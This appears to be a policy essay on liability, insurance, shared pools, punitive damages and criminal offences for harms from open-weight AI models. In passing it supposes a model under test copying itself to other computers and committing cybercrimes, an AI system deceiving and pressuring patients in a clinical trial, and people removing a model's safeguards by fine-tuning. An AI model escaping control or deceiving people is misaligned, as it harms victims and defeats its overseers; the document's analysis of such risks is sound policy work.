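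In 1991 Texas began to require oil and gas operators to have a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the operator fails to clean up its wells. Operators with a clean four-year record could instead pay a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee", and operators chose this option in 76% of licence renewals over the next decade. A 2001 law ended the option, and from March 2002 every operator needed a bond to renew its annual licence. The bond was $2 for each foot of well depth, or a fixed sum of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

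With a surety bond, unlike ordinary insurance, the insurer can demand its money back from the firm after paying the state. This preserves some of the firm's incentive to behave well, and insurers can also ask for collateral from outside the business. A safe, solvent driller typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, while a risky one could pay 10% to 15% or more. Boomhower estimates that a driller with five average wells would pay $330 a year if it was low-risk and $2,475 if it was high-risk. Drillers could deposit their own money instead, but 97% of those with bonds used an insurer or a bank.

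Each firm's renewal month depended on when it had first applied for a licence, so firms could not choose when the rule began to apply to them. Boomhower used this to compare firms that already had to comply with similar firms that did not yet have to. The share of firms leaving the industry rose from about 11% to 16% in the year of the change, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. It rose by about ten percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of firms and barely changed among the largest fifth. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of firms that stayed. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

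Pollution also fell. Firms that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exits because it compares the years before and after the change, and other things could have changed too. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas adopted at the time and found them mostly procedural. Comparing Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change, reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%.

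These results don't show how much of the improvement came from greater care. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) attributes the drop in water violations partly to better practices, but also to small drillers producing less and the worst ones leaving. A study of underground storage tanks, which Boomhower cites, found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, though it used state-level data and could not identify the reason.

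Texas still sets the bond at $2 a foot, although the state estimated in 2024 that plugging a well costs about $16 a foot on average, according to Oil & Gas Watch. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that the cost of plugging one abandoned well rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, and that the state's total bill has grown by 22% a year. Large companies also passed low-value wells to smaller, less profitable firms, with greater environmental risk, according to a study of four states between 1992 and 2023 described by the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. An AI rule that fixed the required cover in dollars could become outdated much faster, as models gain abilities and people put them to new uses.

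Texas also had advantages that a regulator of open weights would lack. Wells do not move, operators must renew their licences every year, and the state knows how many wells each operator has and how deep they are. An operator that stops paying for its bond loses the right to produce.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout has made the most detailed case for compulsory insurance in AI. His employer sells insurance for AI systems, so it could gain from higher demand. His paper states that the company did not fund the research.

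Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, leaving aside its usual purpose of spreading losses. Insurers can monitor their customers, vary premiums with risk, make customers pay part of each loss, refuse cover, and fund safety research. But they can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care. A lack of assets is one reason companies might do so, and Trout adds others. Companies under-invest in safety research because their rivals can copy it, and their founders may be too optimistic. A disaster at one AI developer would also damage the reputation of the others, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, yet each developer considers mainly its own losses.

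An insurer that covers several competing companies can correct some of this, because it benefits from fewer claims whichever customer uses the research it pays for. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings, something individual drivers could not organise themselves.

Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to large, rare accidents that injure outsiders. A maker already has a reason to protect its own buyers, who can take their business elsewhere, but this pressure is much weaker when the victims are outsiders. Rare disasters also leave the most room for overconfidence. He counts harm above $100 million as catastrophic. An example is a model under test that copies itself to other computers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

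Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement to carry modest cover for all kinds of AI harm. His alternative would apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a single company sets up to cover only itself. A captive keeps the risk within the corporate group, so nobody outside has money at stake or a reason to question how careful the company is. Trout would combine this with liability that does not depend on fault, because companies would then have less to gain from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents.

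Under strict liability without insurance, the firm with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion disaster chose the $10 million basic safety regime. If it also had to buy $20 billion of cover from an insurer that could verify its safety regime, a total of $25 billion would be at stake. Trout roughly estimates that $20 billion is the most insurers could sell. The basic regime would then cost the firm $260 million on average, the advanced one $175 million and the comprehensive one $225 million. The firm would choose the advanced regime, which lowers the expected cost to society by $960 million. To make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for the firm, the law would have to require $32.5 billion of cover, which is more than Trout thinks the market could provide.

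The mandate would not help the patient, because a $4 million injury falls far below the $100 million threshold and the three friends are not a major developer. It could help if weights published by a large company caused a disaster, but because it applies only to the largest developers, it would not cover the tens of thousands of people who publish altered models.

### The warning from cyber insurance

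Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, are sceptical of this whole approach. Their paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws on cybersecurity, where companies have been able to insure against hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers achieved much less than the theory predicts, even though they had a clear financial reason to make their customers more secure.

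One reason is that insurers may not learn enough from incidents. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers often send a hacked customer straight to a lawyer, who directs the investigation so that its findings stay confidential in any lawsuit. Investigators may then avoid writing a report. The practice lowers the damages the insurer has to pay, but both the insurer and the customer learn less about what went wrong. Trout lists other failures that sceptics have documented across the insurance industry. Insurers have cut prices too far to win customers, failed to cooperate with each other on safety, and encouraged customers to complete checklists that offer legal protection without reducing the risk.

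Trout's design addresses several of these failures. A single insurer has no rival to undercut it and receives all the industry's claims. Developers that jointly own the insurer would pay for each other's disasters, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. Under no-fault liability, victims don't need evidence of carelessness, so lawyers have less reason to suppress reports.

These replies are persuasive about competition and lawyers but less so about how insurers would learn. After ransomware losses jumped around 2020, many cyber insurers raised prices and began to require basic protections such as a second step at login. They could do this because they were paying thousands of claims a year. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no claims to learn from, so it would have to rely on engineers' judgment about which precautions work. Trout accepts that the probability of such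 events will stay very uncertain for some time. Developers that own the insurer might also prefer low premiums to strict inspections, especially if they all wanted to release models quickly.

### Applying a requirement to open weights

Texas requires drillers to have a bond when they get their annual licence, but a model is published only once. If a supplier buys a one-year policy, uploads the weights and then stops paying, people can still use the copies, so cancelling the policy gives the supplier no reason to renew. The law would have to require a single up-front premium covering claims for many years. Insurers dislike such open-ended promises, partly because they paid asbestos claims for decades under old policies. Cash deposits have a similar problem, because a Texas driller gets its money back after plugging its wells, but a supplier of open weights never reaches a point at which the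 risk is over.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which releases count. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover developers like Mistral and Moonshot but probably miss the friends, who only altered an existing model. A rule limited to commercial releases would miss them too. Requiring a policy for every upload would cover all two million models on Hugging Face. Suppose a hobbyist's translation model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $4 million injury. A fair premium would be $4, but if the insurer spent $200 examining the model and issuing the policy, the hobbyist would have to pay $204. Shavell assumes that insurers have no administrative costs, which is reasonable for nuclear plants but not for small hobby models.

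Hosts are best placed to check for insurance, since they could refuse uploads without proof of it. This would work for suppliers that want to be on Hugging Face and are willing to give their names. Suppliers who want to stay anonymous could use a file-sharing network or a host abroad, and the penalty for uploading without insurance might also be impossible to collect. Roughly one American driver in seven is uninsured, although nearly every state requires insurance and the police can check number plates, and an uploader with a throwaway email address is less likely to be penalized than those drivers are.

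For suppliers that do comply, an insurer could set a price once instead of monitoring the model continuously. Proposals for insuring other AI systems rely on continuous monitoring. For example, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2024 workshop paper by Amir, Chriki and Omer, proposes that insurers track how often AI legal advisers give bad advice and adjust premiums accordingly. Nobody can do this for weights on strangers' computers. But almost all the care that a supplier of open weights can take comes before release, and the original file does not change afterwards. An insurer could therefore examine the training data, repeat the safety tests and try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning before setting the price. This makes Shavell's condition, that insurers can observe care, more realistic for an open model than for a company that changes its safety practices every month.

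The insurer would still struggle to estimate the chance of a claim. Without records of use, it won't hear about most of the harm, so it can't check its estimates against experience. A flaw in a popular base model may also pass to hundreds of altered versions, and an insurer that covered them all could face all the claims in the same month. By contrast, an insurer with 10,000 car policies can predict its total losses fairly well because one crash rarely causes another.

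Compulsory insurance makes up for a distributor's lack of assets, but it doesn't help when victims are unlikely to sue or to prove their claims, because an insurer bases its premium on the judgments it expects to pay rather than on the harm. If victims of the hobbyist's model could win only one time in ten, the premium would be $1,000 without the test and $500 with it, so the test would save no more than it cost. If victims won less often than that, even a perfectly informed insurer would give the hobbyist no reason to test.

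Compulsory insurance would also deter some useful releases that distributors now make only because they could not pay a full judgment. The university laboratory would publish its translation model if a court could collect only $500,000 from it. If it had to buy $4 million of cover under strict liability, the premium would be at least $400,000, four times what publication is worth to the laboratory, and it would not publish. Shavell thinks this deterrent is weaker for businesses, because they can borrow against future profits to pay the premium. The laboratory cannot borrow against benefits that go to clinics.

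Under a negligence rule, a laboratory that had tested its model properly would owe nothing, and its premium would reflect only legal costs and the chance that a jury wrongly found it negligent. Insurance for ordinary harms from free models therefore works better under negligence. Trout's preference for no-fault liability makes more sense for catastrophes, where a few large companies are involved and a dispute about fault could last for years.

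### Deliberate misuse and the market in 2026

Insurance works best for accidents. Trout notes that injurers cannot buy cover for their own intentional attacks and that insurers will never replace the police. The stranger who attacked the clinic could not have insured against the damages. The friends' position is less clear, because the patient's claim against them is for carelessness. American liability policies commonly exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. The friends would say they never wanted anyone to attack a clinic, but the insurer would point out that they trained the model to help with malicious software. Some policies, including those of many bars, also exclude any claim arising from certain crimes, such as assault, whoever commits them.

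If the law let insurers exclude the deliberate removal of safeguards from coverage, the patient would go unpaid in the kind of case that open weights make most likely. Prohibiting that exclusion would probably lead insurers to refuse to cover people who remove safeguards, or to charge them tens of thousands of dollars. For anyone who obeyed it, the insurance requirement would then act as a ban on publishing models with their safeguards removed. That may be a sensible result, but a legislature could achieve it more directly by banning the release of such models.

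Without a mandate, some insurers have moved toward covering AI and others away from it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. These exclusions matter for open-weight models because the business that builds a product on a free model is often the easiest party to sue. If its policy excludes generative AI, the victim can collect only from the business's own assets, and many of these businesses are small.

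Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla arranges policies through Lloyd's of London that cover companies against costly chatbot mistakes, and Trout's employer insures AI agents that pass its audit. These insurers mostly serve businesses that run a system for their own customers, know how often it fails, and earn enough from it to pay a premium. A supplier that gives its weights away can show an insurer test results from before the release, but usually has no record of later failures and no income from the model.

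## Shared liability, public funds and punitive damages

Several proposals address cases where insurers won't provide enough cover. Other AI companies could pay what the liable one cannot, Congress could copy the arrangement that covers nuclear accidents, or the government could act as the insurer of last resort. Courts could also award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe when a company's model causes a smaller injury that the company can afford to compensate.

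### Competitors cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a leading AI company causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other leading companies should pay the rest. The idea comes from state guaranty funds, through which insurers licensed in an American state pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers, up to a limit. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses a similar method to decide what each bank pays for deposit insurance. Unlike Hay and Spier's residual liability, which falls on the product's maker, Friedman's falls on competitors that had no part in the release.

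Shared liability could create moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals will share the bill. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until the liable company has used up all its assets. The firm with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion disaster would still lose all $5 billion, so its incentive to take care would not change. Under strict liability it would still choose the $10 million basic safety regime, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster.

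The firm's competitors would now owe a combined $195 billion if the disaster happened, or $1.95 billion on average. If the firm adopted the comprehensive regime and cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, their expected bill would fall by about $1.76 billion. Switching would cost the firm $145 million more than staying with the basic regime, after allowing for its own lower risk. A competitor responsible for a tenth of the $195 billion would save about $176 million on average, so it could pay the firm's whole extra cost and still save money.

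Friedman expects companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, sharing tools that detect dangerous behaviour in models, or forming a mutual insurer like those that many of the largest American law firms have formed. He suggests the law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. But each company would rather have its competitors do the inspecting and paying, and none can object to a competitor's safety work without knowing what that work involves.

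Trout doubts that the prospect of a later bill is enough to overcome this. In 1975 Congress made nuclear operators cover each other's accidents, with payment due only after one happened. The operators did not start policing each other effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They then founded an institute that inspects plants and a mutual insurer that sells policies only to the institute's members. Four years in one industry is thin evidence, and the operators had much less at stake then than they do now, but this is the closest test of Friedman's mechanism. It suggests that companies take a yearly premium more seriously than a bill that may never come.

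Friedman is not sure that the exhaustion threshold is right for AI. A bankrupt company might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and models might pass to less scrupulous owners. He considers making the other companies pay earlier, for instance once a judgment passes a fixed sum, but that would bring back the moral hazard. If the other companies paid everything above $500 million, the $5 billion firm would expect to lose $10 million with no safety regime and $15 million with the basic one, including the cost of the regime, so it would drop even the basic regime. Friedman would counter this by treating the other companies' payments as loans that the firm must repay, cutting it off from government grants, and giving safer companies smaller shares. The loans would help if the firm survived. The smaller shares would do little, because computing power, model size and revenue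 measure a company's size rather than how careful it is.

He also points out that limited assets already create moral hazard at the victims' expense, and that moving this cost to competitors puts it on companies that can do something about it. This is his best argument, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

The pool would also have limits. Weil has said that a related idea, making everyone involved in a disaster jointly liable, raises the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten. For Friedman's pool, the increase depends on which company fails. If a start-up fails and Alphabet is in the pool, the money available to victims grows enormously. If Alphabet fails, the other members might add a few times Alphabet's own assets. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and no pool of AI companies could pay that.

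### When the liable party is outside the pool

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) proposes a pool whose members are again the frontier companies. The patient in the clinic case would get nothing from it, because the three friends are not a frontier company and a $4 million injury is not a catastrophe. If a hobbyist's altered model caused a large enough disaster, the pool would pay only if a member were also liable, for example because it had released the base model carelessly.

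A legislature could go further and make the pool pay for disasters caused by anyone who alters a member's model. Members would then insure thousands of strangers they cannot inspect. Their surest way to pay less would be to stop publishing weights and press other members to stop. Companies that keep their models closed, like Anthropic, would have a strong reason to lobby against open release because they would be paying for releases that earned them nothing.

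If a Chinese laboratory such as Moonshot did not pay a judgment, its money in Beijing would be out of reach but not exhausted, so the law would have to treat an uncollectable judgment like a bankruptcy. American companies would then cover Moonshot's disasters, but American courts could not easily make Moonshot contribute to theirs. State guaranty funds avoid this problem because insurers need a licence to do business, and the state can act against any that do not pay their share. States lack this means of enforcement against AI laboratories, which need no licence to publish model weights.

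The formula would also need changing. A company that gives its models away earns little from them, so a share that rises with AI revenue would be smaller for Mistral than for a rival that sells access to a similar closed model. If open release makes a disaster more likely and harder to stop, Mistral's share should be the larger one. Adding a charge for publishing weights would correct this, but someone would have to decide how large to make it.

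### How the American nuclear scheme works

The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators cover each other's accidents. Congress passed it in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and has extended it to the end of 2065. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes several layers of funding for people living near a plant.

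| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums, due only after an accident | Operators of all large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the money above | The same operators, up to another $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
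| Further relief | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry's liability is capped at the total of the first three rows, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts at about $16.3 billion. Victims of the worst accidents could wait years for all of it, because the federal regulations in eCFR's *Title 10* limit what each reactor owes for one accident to $24.7 million a year. At that rate, an operator would need more than six years to pay the full $158 million. At Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available, so the other operators did not have to contribute.

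Operators can't easily avoid paying. Each year they must prove they could pay the retrospective premium, with a bond, a letter of credit, government securities held by a third party, or accounts showing they could raise the cash within three months. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim over all its property, suspend its licence and eventually revoke it. As with the Texas drillers, this works because the operator needs a licence to keep operating.

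Power reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the shared layer and typically need between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover, depending on their power and how many people live nearby. Exempting them makes sense because a small reactor contains less radioactive material, but it would make less sense to exempt small suppliers of AI models for the same reason. The three friends who altered a strong model, for example, published nearly everything that a large company's training had put into it.

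### Trout's nuclear model for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying much of this for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of the underlying model would be strictly liable, with few defences. Its liability would be limited (capped) and exclusive (victims could sue nobody else), and it would have to insure itself up to the cap.

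Trout argues that a liability cap need not encourage carelessness, because a company's assets already limit what it can lose. A legal cap well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would put more money at risk than there is now. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Exclusive liability lets insurers offer more cover, because an insurer of several companies in the same supply chain would otherwise have to set money aside for each of them to cover the same accident. It also saves the cost of arguing over who pays what. The American nuclear scheme has much the same effect, because the operator's insurance covers whoever turns out to be liable.

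Scholars judge the nuclear precedent differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits it with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market and electricity companies the cover they needed to build plants, and notes that it has earned the government modest net revenue. Weil thinks the combination of capped liability and tight regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power. These views are compatible, since the paper praises the insurance and Weil points to the regulations, which Congress strengthened in 1974.

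Weil mainly objects that a cap moves the worst losses onto the public. That may be tolerable for reactors, because engineers know how to make them safe and regulators can make operators do it. Nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the largest disasters themselves. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to prevent harm. Trout's reply about assets partly answers this objection. A $25 billion cap with insurance would increase the amount at stake for the $5 billion firm, but would reduce it for Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars.

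### Whom exclusive liability would name

Exclusive liability requires the law to choose one liable party before an accident. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, who remains the operator even if someone else obtains the design, but several people and companies may have contributed to an open-weight model.

If the law always held only the original developer liable, victims could often collect, and Google or Meta would have a strong reason to leave dangerous abilities out of the models they publish. Tsalidis's (2026) model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, supports this choice with the finding that no victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure harm on this scale. But the friends who removed the safeguards would owe nothing, even if they had money. Trout argues for holding developers liable because they can usually prevent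 accidents most cheaply, and because the operator's part shrinks as models become more autonomous. This argument is weaker when people further down the chain have deliberately retrained the model.

Holding only the last person to alter the model liable would be worse. The patient would lose any claim against the original developer and could sue only the friends, who can't pay. A company that wanted to publish a risky model could avoid liability by letting a small partner make a minor change and release the result. The law could ignore minor changes, but courts would then have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a model somebody else's. Some models also have no single origin because their makers merged the weights of several others.

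Weil prefers to let the victim choose whom to sue. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he was asked about a model that one company trains, another fine-tunes and a third deploys. He said the victim could potentially sue all three. In most American states, a victim who wins against several defendants can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that defendant can then seek a share from the others. This rule suits open weights better than exclusive liability does, because the victim can pursue whoever turns out to have money. But insurers would offer less cover, because they could not tell in advance which customers would have to pay.

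### Government as the last insurer

Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government cover the disasters that private insurers cannot. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Trout argues that the government is already an insurer in practice, because nobody would believe a promise to leave disaster victims without help, and that charging fees in advance would at least get it something in return for that coverage.

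Whether such a charge prevents harm depends on how the government sets it. A flat levy pays victims but gives suppliers no reason to take care. For example, a tax of 75 cents on each dose, for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds the US program that compensates people injured by vaccines. A manufacturer with an excellent safety record pays the same as one with a poor record, so any pressure to make vaccines safer has to come from regulators. Under the nuclear scheme, the government used to charge each plant a fee for extra protection in proportion to its maximum power. Trout observes that this fee could not have encouraged operators to take any precaution except designing a smaller plant.

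A fund might cover 1,000 people in the position of the hobbyist with $50,000, whose $500 test would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million loss. If none of them runs the test, the expected claims are $10 million, and the fund can pay them by charging each person $10,000. A hobbyist who runs the test reduces the expected claims by $5,000, but if the fund splits the saving among everyone, that hobbyist's own charge falls by only $5, so nobody will spend $500 on the test. The fund compensates victims in full, but it reduces accidents only to the extent that the levy deters people from publishing models.

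A charge that depended on testing would lead every hobbyist to test, just as an insurance premium does when the insurer can observe care. It would also let people with safe models pay less. Under the flat levy, the hobbyist whose translation model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm would pay $10,000 for an expected harm of $4.

Trout therefore wants the government to price the risk by surveying experts and developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answers are more common than the group predicted. In theory this rewards honest and careful answers, though Trout says it needs more testing. Developers would still want to understate the risk of their own models, so the government could leave out each developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee. It would also fine participants who collude and reward whistleblowers.

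The survey would encourage care only if the experts were told what precautions each developer had taken and asked to account for them. Trout's sample question is how likely a certain disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Answers to that question would raise the fee for large models, but two developers with equally large models would pay the same even if only one had removed dangerous material from its training data.

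Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with a matching rule that favours projects several developers support. Under the usual formula, the total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The rule reduces each company's incentive to let its rivals pay for research that everyone can use.

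The proposal fits open weights poorly. The fee is due when a developer trains a model, before it decides whether to publish the weights, so publishing would cost nothing extra unless the government added a second charge. The fee would also miss the friends, who only altered an existing model, and they could evade a charge on uploads as easily as an insurance requirement. The government could instead collect from businesses it can find, such as cloud companies and large hosts. That money could pay the patient's $4 million, an advantage over every other design here, but this funding would not have given the friends any reason to test their model.

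*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can let companies keep their profits while the public pays for losses, and can encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. It finds little scholarly support for entirely state-funded schemes, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits from it. Friedman's pool and the nuclear premiums avoid much of this problem by making the industry pay first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government could demand security measures, transparency and premiums in exchange for promising to cover the largest losses. Trout notes that such a promise would be worthless in a disaster that also destroyed the government.

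### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil's solution relies only on the company's own money. Courts award punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation to punish the defendant and discourage others. Weil would have courts award them when a model causes a harm that the company can pay for, but in a way that suggests the model could easily have caused a catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The company would then pay for the larger risk it took as well as the harm it caused.

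His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving and pressuring them. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

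The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a smaller case was bound to happen. If a company had only a one-in-ten chance of ever facing such a case, the award would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect on its decision. In general:

extra award = (chance of catastrophe × damage from it) ÷ chance that a smaller case ends in a judgment

If a company with $5 billion in assets publishes a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, the expected harm is $200 million. Without punitive damages, the company expects to lose only $5 million from the disaster.

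| Chance that a smaller case ends in a judgment | Extra award needed | What the company expects to pay in punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 4% | $5 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $20 billion | $50 million |
| 0.1% | $200 billion | $5 million |

In the first row, a $50 million precaution that halved the chance of disaster would also halve the award, saving the company $100 million on average, so the company would take the precaution. In the third row, the precaution would cut the award from $20 billion to $10 billion. Either sum would bankrupt the company, so the precaution would save it almost nothing.

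Weil accepts this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He calculates that if there are 1,000 smaller cases for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as anyone could insure. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. He sees no strong reason to expect so few smaller cases, but he would consider requiring government approval for new models if there were. A company might also fix the minor failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Awards would then have to rise as the smaller cases became rarer. Weil would therefore give the largest awards for small harms whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk.

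Open release makes all of this harder. If only one victim in ten can prove which model an attacker used, a 10% chance of a smaller case becomes a 1% chance of a judgment, and the company moves from the first row of the table to the third. A warning is also less useful once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

Punitive damages add no deterrence for suppliers with little money. The three friends would already lose everything to the patient's $4 million judgment. An anonymous uploader would not pay compensatory or punitive damages, and Chinese courts could refuse to enforce most of the punitive award. Weil's design therefore mainly deters large companies with assets where the victims live, which were already the easiest suppliers to deter.

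### Constitutional limits and the jury's estimate

American law would have to change before courts could use punitive damages this way. Most courts require malice or recklessness, and Weil admits that victims could rarely prove either in AI cases. A developer that knew of a serious danger might already be liable for punitive damages, as Ramakrishnan argues, but a careful developer that misjudged the risk would not.

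The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of the award. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be valid. In Weil's clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. The Court held in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, though they may consider the risk to others when judging how bad the conduct was. That ruling creates a difficulty for the proposal, because nearly all the money relates to people whom the model never hurt.

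Weil replies that the awards he proposes serve the accepted purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter when ordinary damages would not, and that some precedents allow high ratios. In 1993, for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. He adds that state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but he prefers that legislatures do it in advance so that companies know the rule before they act. This is a good answer on recklessness but a weaker one on due process, because a legislature cannot override the Constitution and the 1993 case involved a fraudulent scheme, not an accident.

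Trout also objects that juries' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are likely to be erratic, and that companies may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that every way of reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury has more evidence than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He told Filan that juries need only be right on average.

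When a defendant's assets are limited, erratic juries would make it less careful than accurate juries would, even if their awards are right on average. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it at $1 billion or $7 billion. The company with $5 billion would pay $1 billion or $5 billion, an average of $3 billion rather than the correct $4 billion, because its assets limit what it pays when an award is too high but don't increase what it pays when an award is too low.

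An economic model by Chen supports part of Weil's idea. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society, even when it slows their research. But where research could specifically reduce the most extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

Weil himself acknowledges that damages cannot address every risk of open release. If Meta published a strong model and a terrorist used a modified version to build a weapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But the release might also teach rival laboratories enough to catch up, and a leading company might then rush out a dangerous system to stay ahead. People injured by that system could not realistically sue Meta, even though Meta's release had raised the risk. Weil concludes that some direct regulation of open release may be needed.

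## Penalties and release rules that do not depend on payment

The designs so far all rely on someone paying for an injury. A government can also forbid a dangerous release, or punish the person responsible, before anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gave four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules. Rules have the advantage when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably never be sued, and many suppliers of open weights fit both descriptions. Liability has the advantage when private parties understand their own risks better than officials do. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everyone.

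A law that required the $500 test, with a $10,000 fine for publishing a model without it, could influence the hobbyist with $50,000, for whom the threat of damages was too weak to make the test worth running. The hobbyist could pay the fine, and would run the test if the authorities caught more than one offender in twenty. No victim would have to prove which model an attacker used, because the offence would be skipping the test.

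The rule makes sense only if the test is worth its cost, and officials may not know when it is. The hobbyist's translation model causes only $4 of expected harm. Requiring a $500 test for each of the two million models on Hugging Face would cost $1 billion, most of it wasted. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. A modest minimum standard could bind suppliers with little money, and the threat of damages could push richer ones to do more.

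### Crimes of making or supplying a tool

Prison can deter people who have no assets. The United Kingdom has used that threat against the makers of AI tools as well as people who create illegal images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two offences that cover programs, electronic files and online services.

| | Generators of child sexual abuse images | Generators of fake intimate images |
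|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Test | Someone made or adapted the thing for this use | A reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for this use |
| Main defence | A supplier or possessor did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the pictured person's consent |
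| Longest sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Where it applies | Whole of the UK | England and Wales |
| Status | Not in force by late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), written by the ministers responsible for the bill, confirms that the offence on intimate images covers AI models as well as apps and websites, and that it targets suppliers, not users. Someone who trains an image model to undress people in photographs and uploads it for free therefore commits a crime when they upload it. The prosecution does not have to show a sale or an injury.

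General-purpose models are mostly outside these offences. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that the child abuse offence was a response to fine-tuned models. Four peers pointed out in a proposal, published in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), that people could still use general-purpose models to make such images. The proposal would have required online services to assess and report that risk, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue for some that refused to act. Parliament did not include it in the offence.

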